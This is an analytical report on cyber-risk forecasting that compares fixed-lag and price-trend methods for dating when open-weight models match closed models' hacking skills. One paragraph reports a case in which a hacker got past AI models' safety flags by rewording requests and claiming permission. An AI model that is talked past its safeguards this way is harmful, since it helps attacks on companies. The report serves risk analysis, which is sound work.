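Criminals were interested in open models well before GLM-5.3. In June, Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reported that people on Russian-language hacking forums were discussing how easily they could bypass GLM-5.2's safeguards. Forum talk is weak evidence of attacks, but it shows that within weeks such models had reached people who wanted to misuse them.

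Better evidence had appeared by November. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" in attacks since September, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). Attackers were combining automated tools with cheap open models or illegally resold access to closed ones. The attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent, but the centre found nothing novel in the attacks themselves and thought good security practice would have prevented nearly all of those it had seen.

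The number of ordinary attacks increased, as one would expect if falling prices mattered more than new skills. The increase began soon after Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights, but GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 were also available by then, so the timing doesn't link it to any one model. Also, someone who can buy time on a closed model from a reseller doesn't need to wait for an open one, so their lag is close to zero until the developer notices and closes the account.

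Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026) reports that the number of software flaws recorded that year had passed 100,000 by mid-November, more than twice the 2025 figure. The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. The share that attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4%, so they are exploiting about twice as many flaws as before. Defenders find many of the new flaws, so the total is a poor measure of danger.

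Hackers took billions of dollars from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance in October, and The Record reported in November that the FBI blamed North Korea. We can learn little about open models from this theft, the largest of the autumn, because a state's hackers don't have to wait for prices to fall.

### Did attackers need the skill?

In September, before the centre's report, Sanabria (2026) argued in *There's now a Cyber Weapon Index* that most attackers had little use for AI that could discover new flaws. They want easy money, and years-old flaws still get them into plenty of companies. Sanabria knew of attackers who used AI to improve phishing messages, copy websites and carry out parts of an attack, but saw no rise in the use of previously unknown flaws.

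Sanabria was discussing a new benchmark from the consultancy Booz Allen, on which only Mythos and GPT-6 Astra could reliably take over a test network, though GLM-5.2 occasionally succeeded. The benchmark did not include costs, and Sanabria thought that even a five-figure bill might discourage attackers, at least until open models could complete an attack reliably. That doubt was reasonable in mid-September, but six weeks later Ament and colleagues reported working attacks on Firefox for about $1,000 each. The National Cyber Security Centre's findings still support Sanabria's larger point that cost matters to attackers, because those it observed were using AI to do familiar things for less money.

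The blogger jyn argued the other side in September, writing that almost anyone with some savings could run GLM-5.3 Flash, a smaller version of GLM-5.3, day and night, and that attacks would need hardly any human involvement. The claim about cost is roughly right for a short campaign. The model's 320 billion parameters, stored at four bits each, would fit on three H100 chips, and $1,000 would rent them for about a week. A full year would cost more than $50,000, which is beyond the budget of RAND's lone professional, though buying consumer cards could be cheaper. The claim about human involvement is harder to accept, because most published tests use simulated networks without defenders, and real criminals still have to choose victims and collect the money.

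Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, changed his tone more than his position. Earlier in the autumn he had argued that if the weights of Mythos had leaked in April, the world would have been "more or less fine", with more incidents, but as an acceleration of existing trends. His evidence was that GLM-5.3 had reached a similar level and little had visibly changed more than a month after its release. He wrote that those who warned of severe damage had in effect made a prediction that could be proved wrong.

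A run of critical flaws in widely used software followed, which some people called "Black October". In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, published on 30 October, Lambert (2026) still largely stands by his earlier argument but says he is nervous about it and is not a cyber expert. He now thinks "fine" undersells what is coming for anyone who hadn't expected a turbulent period. He sees technology companies having to work much harder on security, but he doesn't see public infrastructure going down. He also uses the Firefox study to show how many things have to go right for an attacker. Even with a flaw to exploit, someone still has to build a website and get people to visit it.

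Lambert is right that the worst warnings had not come true by the end of October, and the National Cyber Security Centre's account in November doesn't contradict him. But two months is a short test, and the release of GLM-5.3 is an imperfect substitute for a leak of Mythos Preview's weights in April, which would have given defenders no head start. By the time Z.ai released GLM-5.3, the members of Project Glasswing had been using Mythos Preview for about four months. Fasano and colleagues say the members found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities with it, though Infosecurity Magazine reported in November that VulnCheck could count only 217 marked as fixed in Anthropic's public list.

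## Both methods tested on the 2026 cyber record

When a closed model reaches a new level of hacking skill, a forecaster can add the usual lag to predict the month when an open-weight model will first match it. This is a benchmark forecast plus a fixed lag, and it needs no price data. A full frontier forecast is worth the extra work only if it predicts better.

### Adding a fixed lag

AISI put the lag at 6 to 10 months for open models from most of 2025, and at 4 to 7 months for two released in April and June 2026. The table applies both ranges to four milestones from 2026. AISI and Epoch AI measured the lags, but the forecasts are this report's own calculations from published dates and scores.

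| What the closed model did | Forecast with a 6–10 month lag | Forecast with a 4–7 month lag | First open-weight match |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4's score on Epoch AI's cyber index (March) | September 2026 to January 2027 | July to October 2026 | August at the latest (GLM-5.3) |
| Mythos Preview's first complete run of The Last Ones (April) | October 2026 to February 2027 | August to November 2026 | July (Kimi K3) |
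| Mythos Preview's score on Epoch AI's cyber index (April) | October 2026 to February 2027 | August to November 2026 | None by mid-October |
| Mythos 5's results on AISI's new networks (June) | December 2026 to April 2027 | October 2026 to January 2027 | November (Kimi K3.1 Pro) |

The longer lag gave dates that were too late for all three milestones open models have reached. The shorter lag was right for two, but the third, Kimi K3's single complete run, came a month before the predicted range began. For Mythos 5, the midpoint of the range was about two weeks late with the shorter lag and about three months late with the longer one.

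AISI published both ranges only in July, so an outsider could not have used them when Mythos 5 came out in June. But Epoch AI had estimated in May that open models were about four months behind on general skills. Adding four months to June gives October. Moonshot put Kimi K3.1 Pro on sale that month and released the weights a month later. Epoch AI's estimate from the previous autumn, about three months, would have given September.

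These are good results for such a simple method, but they rest on only four overlapping milestones. The Mythos 5 row also makes the method look somewhat better than it is, because AISI reported the match after testing both models. If Kimi K3.1 Pro had been a little weaker, the natural comparison would have been with an older closed model, and the lag would have been longer. A stricter test would specify the closed model, the benchmark and the passing score before any open model had attempted the benchmark.

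### What people expected at the time

Signed expectations from the spring and summer are hard to score when they give no date for the expected outcome. Fasano and colleagues later recalled that Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview in April partly because it expected the model's skill to spread "eventually". This expectation was correct, but it would also have been correct if the skill had taken five years to spread.

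Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, was more specific about the outcome but also gave no date. In late June he argued that governments should prepare for a world in which everyone has a model as good as Mythos 5 running on a desktop computer. By November anyone could download a model that good, Kimi K3.1 Pro, but at four bits per parameter it would fill the memory of almost 50 gaming graphics cards.

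Two older trends give different dates for when a desktop computer will be able to run a model as good as Mythos 5. Epoch AI's lag of 6 to 12 months for consumer hardware implies that such a model will run on one gaming card by June 2027. The densing law implies mid-2028, because shrinking a model from 1,500 gigabytes to 32 takes about five and a half halvings at 3.5 months each. The later date seems more likely for long attacks on networks, because the earlier one is based on general benchmarks on which small models do well.

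### The price trend against AISI's prices

If the price of a fixed level of skill falls 5- to 10-fold a year, it should fall about 2- to 2.6-fold in five months. AISI's comparisons of open and closed models with similar results allow a rough check.

| Closed and open model | Months between releases | Predicted fall in price | Measured ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.2, narrow tasks | 4 | 1.7 to 2.2 | 2.5 |
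| Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, narrow tasks | 5 | 2.0 to 2.6 | 45 |
| Opus 4.5 and GLM-5.2, simulated network | just under 7 | 2.6 to 3.8 | 1.8 |

The trend was roughly right for one pair, too fast for another and far too slow for DeepSeek. A 45-fold fall in five months would be about 9,000-fold over a year if it continued, which is an implausible rate of progress. Most of the fall is presumably a difference between two companies' prices, which can lower the cost only once.

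The comparison isn't an entirely fair test of the trend, which describes the cheapest model at each level of skill, because Opus 4.5 may not have been the cheapest at its level even when it came out. The network figures also compare runs of 100 million tokens, so they reflect token prices and would miss any savings from a model that finished the same work with fewer tokens. Even with those allowances, a forecaster who knew the right yearly rate could not have predicted what a particular cheap model would cost.

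An attacker cares about DeepSeek's actual price, whatever the reason for it. In April 2026 the price of some easy cyber tasks fell in a single step by as much as it would have fallen over the next 20 to 28 months at the trend rate. Defenders who had planned for the average rate of decline would have prepared far too late.

### Two errors in the benchmark forecast

The fixed lag starts only once somebody has seen the skill in a closed model. To forecast from January 2026, the benchmark method also had to predict when that would happen, and that prediction failed. Even the faster of AISI's two trends reached an eight-hour cyber time horizon only in August 2027, but Mythos Preview solved all the eight-hour tasks in April 2026.

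Adding the lag of five and a half months to August 2027 gives early 2028 for an open model with that skill. If matching Mythos 5 means that Kimi K3.1 Pro could also do those tasks, the forecast was more than a year too late. The lag was about right, so almost all of the error comes from the predicted date of first appearance. A full frontier forecast would probably have made the same mistake, because it also estimates its rate from past models, and none of them had jumped like that.

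AISI wrote that its evidence could not show when AI would reach any particular threshold, or how the skill would work against defended systems. A benchmark trend also does not measure who has access to the models. The best score rose sharply in April, but the tools available to people outside the small group with access to Mythos Preview did not change.

Uren describes a case from the same period, reported by OALABS Research, in which a hacker broke into at least 14 companies using Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, both ordinary products by then. The hacker was not very skilled, and gave vague instructions, leaving Claude to research targets and write the attack code. In more than 1,000 sessions, GPT-5.2 flagged one request and Opus 4.5 flagged nine. The hacker reworded those and claimed to have permission. Uren thinks Qwen 3.6, an open model small enough to run locally, could now do the same work. So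 models already had the combination of cost, speed and skill needed to attack poorly defended companies months before the headline scores jumped.

### Five premises of a frontier forecast

Attackers need several things at once, and a trend in one score can't date a combination. This is the argument for forecasting the whole frontier. To get a usable date from it, a forecaster has to accept five further premises:

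1. Forecasters know which attributes matter.
2. Released models show where the frontier is.
3. The skills that an attack needs arrive together.
4. The frontier keeps moving at about its past rate.
5. The price of the model is what holds attackers back.

The record of 2026 raises trouble for all of them, in different degrees.

### Choosing the attributes

The fighter forecasts misdated the F-5E because they did not measure range, which its designers had sacrificed. A similar problem affected comparisons of Mythos Preview with GPT-5.5. In the spring, many of the benchmarks used were nearly saturated, meaning that both models scored close to the maximum. Epoch AI explains that the April version of Mythos Preview was much better at developing exploits, but these scores could hardly show the difference, which harder tests later revealed.

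Public benchmarks can also make open models look better than they are. The forum post *How far behind are open models?* compares public tests with private ones, which developers cannot train for, and finds that the public tests understate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two. Part of this difference may come from hosting companies that degrade the open models they run, although the testers say they chose their hosts carefully. If the factor is right, a lag of four months on public tests could really be nearly eight.

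A defender of frontier forecasts can answer that a benchmark trend has the same problem and relies on a single attribute, while a frontier forecaster can add a private test or a long network attack and require a model to pass that as well. This is a good answer in principle, but each new attribute needs a few years of comparable results, and AISI's newest networks have been in use for only months. The premise is therefore only partly true for cyber skill, and forecasters should expect to revise their list of attributes.

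### Models that nobody has released

Developers keep some models private and weaken others. Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Mythos 5 in AISI's tests even after Moonshot had reduced the model's hacking skills. Either the cuts were mild or the original would have done better, and in either case the published scores would understate what Moonshot can build.

Scores can also change without a release. AISI tested two versions of Mythos Preview within weeks of each other, and only the later one completed the Cooling Tower network. A forecaster using one date and one score for "Mythos Preview" would have got either the date or the skill wrong.

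This matters less for most attackers. An amateur cannot use a model that exists only inside a laboratory, so the released frontier is the one to forecast. State agencies, however, may steal a private model, and forecasters will have no public data to date their access. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can also train it further, perhaps restoring what the developer removed. An open model's released score is therefore better treated as a minimum, and the forecast date as the latest that defenders should plan on.

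### Skills that arrive months apart

Open models matched the closed ones on different skills at very different times. Kimi K3 completed a whole simulated network in July but never took full control of the browser component in ExploitBench. GLM-5.3, released in August, was still five points behind Mythos Preview on Epoch AI's index in October.

Citizen Hacker's *When does the capability Anthropic refused to release become available to everyone?*, an anonymous website from April, shows one way to deal with this. It tracked the best scores among models without Mythos Preview's restrictions on three tests: GPQA-Diamond for reasoning, SWE-bench Pro for software, and CyberGym, in which models try to reproduce more than 1,500 real vulnerabilities. It fitted an S-shaped curve to the scores on each test, and its forecast was the date when the last of the three curves would reach Mythos Preview's score.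 It resampled the data 1,000 times to get a range for that date.

The latest of the dates is only a lower bound, because a different model may lead on each of the three tests. The inputs were also less consistent than they look. The best open model was 6.1 points behind on reasoning, and according to the site, the gap was closing by about two points a quarter. At that rate it would close around January 2027, yet the site also said reasoning would not be the bottleneck.

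CyberGym was the quickest of the three to become outdated. Citizen Hacker gave Mythos Preview's score as 83.1%. In August, GLM-5.3 scored 84.5%, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). On that test alone, an open model caught up in about four months, well before AISI found a comparable result on its networks.

The site put the cost of one of Anthropic's searches for flaws in the OpenBSD operating system at about $20,000 for 1,000 runs. Assuming that costs fall 10- to 100-fold a year, it predicted that the same search would cost under $5,000 by the time open models caught up. At the 5- to 10-fold rate, the cost would have fallen to between $5,200 and $7,800 by November, so the site's prediction was somewhat optimistic.

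A frontier method avoids the problem with the latest date by scoring whole models instead of separate records. But it would also have had to account for the uneven pace at which missing skills arrive. Z.ai reports in its model card for GLM-5.3 that the largest gains over GLM-5.2 were in the later stages of an attack, where scores on exploitation benchmarks more than doubled in about two months. Z.ai had trained the model on cyber tasks, but still writes that the skill "developed faster than we expected". If a developer cannot predict its own model's weakest skill two months ahead, outsiders will probably struggle to do so too.

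### Chip rules and the rate of change

A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, November 2026). Chinese developers had been able to use Nvidia chips in overseas data centres without importing them. The Business Times, citing unnamed sources, reported in November that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses this access entirely.

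The effect on the lag is smaller than that sounds. Suppose an open developer is *L* months behind whenever it releases a model, and releases one every *G* months. A closed model that comes out at a random time then waits on average

*L* + *G*/2 months

for an open match. Doubling *G* from 6 to 12 months adds three months to the average wait and up to six in the worst case. If Z.ai or DeepSeek releases a strong model in between, the increase is smaller. The rule would have to slow all of them, and *L* itself would have to grow, before the lag returned to the level of 2025.

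*L* would probably grow somewhat. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in the November issue of *The Epoch Brief* that 72% of the world's AI computing has gone to the United States since 2022 and about 10% to China. Chinese developers have partly made up for their smaller share by improving models they had already trained. GLM-5.3 uses the same base model as GLM-5.2, and Moonshot AI built Kimi K3.1 Pro from Kimi K3 in about three months. These upgrades are cheaper than starting again, but a developer can presumably improve one base model only so far.

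Such controls may also not work well. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that US science adviser Michael Kratsios has accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on the outputs of Anthropic's Fable and of having access to export-controlled Nvidia chips. If the accusation is true, Moonshot had access to the chips despite earlier rules, and its progress depended partly on Fable's outputs, which chip controls don't restrict.

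Closed models may not improve at a steady pace either. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 on Epoch AI's general index in November, which Bogaart and colleagues say is above the earlier trend for reasoning models. Because closed models are improving faster and Chinese developers are short of chips, the lag looks more likely to grow than to shrink in 2027. A longer lag wouldn't affect models already released, because no rule can recall their weights.

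A frontier forecaster can reply that a rate doesn't have to be constant to be useful, provided the forecaster refits it often and the range allows for changes. I see no way to allow for those changes without widening the range.

### When the model is the cheap part

A price forecast is most useful when the model accounts for most of the cost of an attack. Suppose an operation costs $50,000 and $1,000 of that pays for AI. A tenfold fall in the model's price saves less than 2% of the total. The model might still make the operation possible for someone who could not have done it before, but then its skill matters much more than its price.

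Biology is the clearest example, because it requires physical work in a laboratory. Two trials from 2026 tested computer tasks and laboratory work separately. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, novices with AI models were about four times as accurate at answering questions and solving problems on a computer as those with only the internet. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, a randomised trial by the research group Active Site, tested 153 novices in a real laboratory. About 5% of those with AI completed the full set of core tasks, compared with about 7% of those with only the internet, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

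The laboratory trial doesn't rule out a modest benefit. The group with AI did somewhat better on four of the five separate tasks, and newer models may provide better instruction. But halving the price of those models would not have improved anyone's manual skill or laboratory equipment. Benchmark scores on written questions had already risen a lot before the trial began, and that trend would have been misleading for the same reason.

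Hacking is closer to the ideal case, because a model can do most of the work itself and copies cost little. But the Firefox attacks still needed a website and visitors as well as $1,000 of computing. The frontier method can include such costs by using the price of a complete, successful operation as its attribute. Hardly anyone has measured that price, and for biology there are good reasons not to publish it.

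### The range after three years of prices

Farmer and Lafond's formula for the error of a price forecast, which fitted batteries fairly well, uses the yearly rate of price change, the size of the yearly shocks and the length of the record. A sevenfold yearly fall, the middle of the usual range for AI, changes the natural logarithm of the price by about −1.95 a year. For that rate, their fitted line gives a standard deviation of about 1.5 for the shocks. The table gives the factor by which the price could be above or below the central forecast, with 95% probability.

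| Yearly changes in the data | 6 months ahead | 1 year ahead | 2 years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 9 | 30 | 210 |
| 2 | 10 | 37 | 360 |

With only three yearly changes as data, the price forecast for next year ranges from a 200-fold fall to a fourfold rise. The rise is unrealistic, because buyers can usually still get last year's model at last year's price. The shock size is also an extrapolation, because most of the technologies used to fit the line improved much more slowly than AI, but it isn't obviously too large. The price of matching GPT-4's science score fell 75-fold in the year to March 2024, and about fourfold the next year if nothing cheaper came out after Phi 4. The standard deviation of those two changes is 2.0, compared with 2.2 from the fitted line.

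A 20-fold fall should take about 18 months at the central rate, with a standard error of 14 months. Even when the predicted wait is only five months, the standard error is more than six months. The fixed lag was wrong about Mythos 5 by two weeks at its midpoint, and by three months with the older figure. So far, the lag has predicted the date of an open-weight match better than prices have, and prices are useful mainly for checking whether the match will be affordable.

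### A forecast for 2027

The central forecast is that by 15 April 2027 an open-weight model will match GPT-6 Astra's score on Epoch AI's cyber index at no more than half of Astra's price. At its highest setting, Astra costs $6.24 per task on Artificial Analysis' index, so the limit is $3.12. There should be about an 80% chance that the match comes between mid-January and mid-October 2027.

Astra was available by mid-September 2026. A lag of 4 to 7 months gives a date between mid-January and mid-April 2027, with a midpoint at the start of March. The central date adds six weeks to that midpoint because the chip rule may lengthen the wait, and the end of the range adds the full six months to the longest lag. Progress on the index gives a similar early date. The best closed score rose 14 points between March and September, and Mantell and Stewart put Astra 11 points ahead of GLM-5.3 in October.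 If open models improve as fast as the closed ones did, they will close that gap by late January.

The price condition should be met by then, but it could still delay the match. At the usual rates, prices fall 2.6- to 3.8-fold in seven months. But GLM-5.2 was only 1.8 times cheaper than Opus 4.5 on the simulated network, and a gap that size would just miss the limit. The first open model to reach Astra's score may also be very large and cost more than $3.12, in which case the match would have to wait for a cheaper one.

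Epoch AI may rescale its index, so the comparison should use whatever score it gives Astra at the time. The forecast fails if a qualifying model's weights come out before mid-January, or if none are out by mid-October. If an open model matches Astra's score between those dates but none does so for $3.12 or less, the fixed lag will have predicted the skill correctly, but the price trend will have been wrong about the cost.
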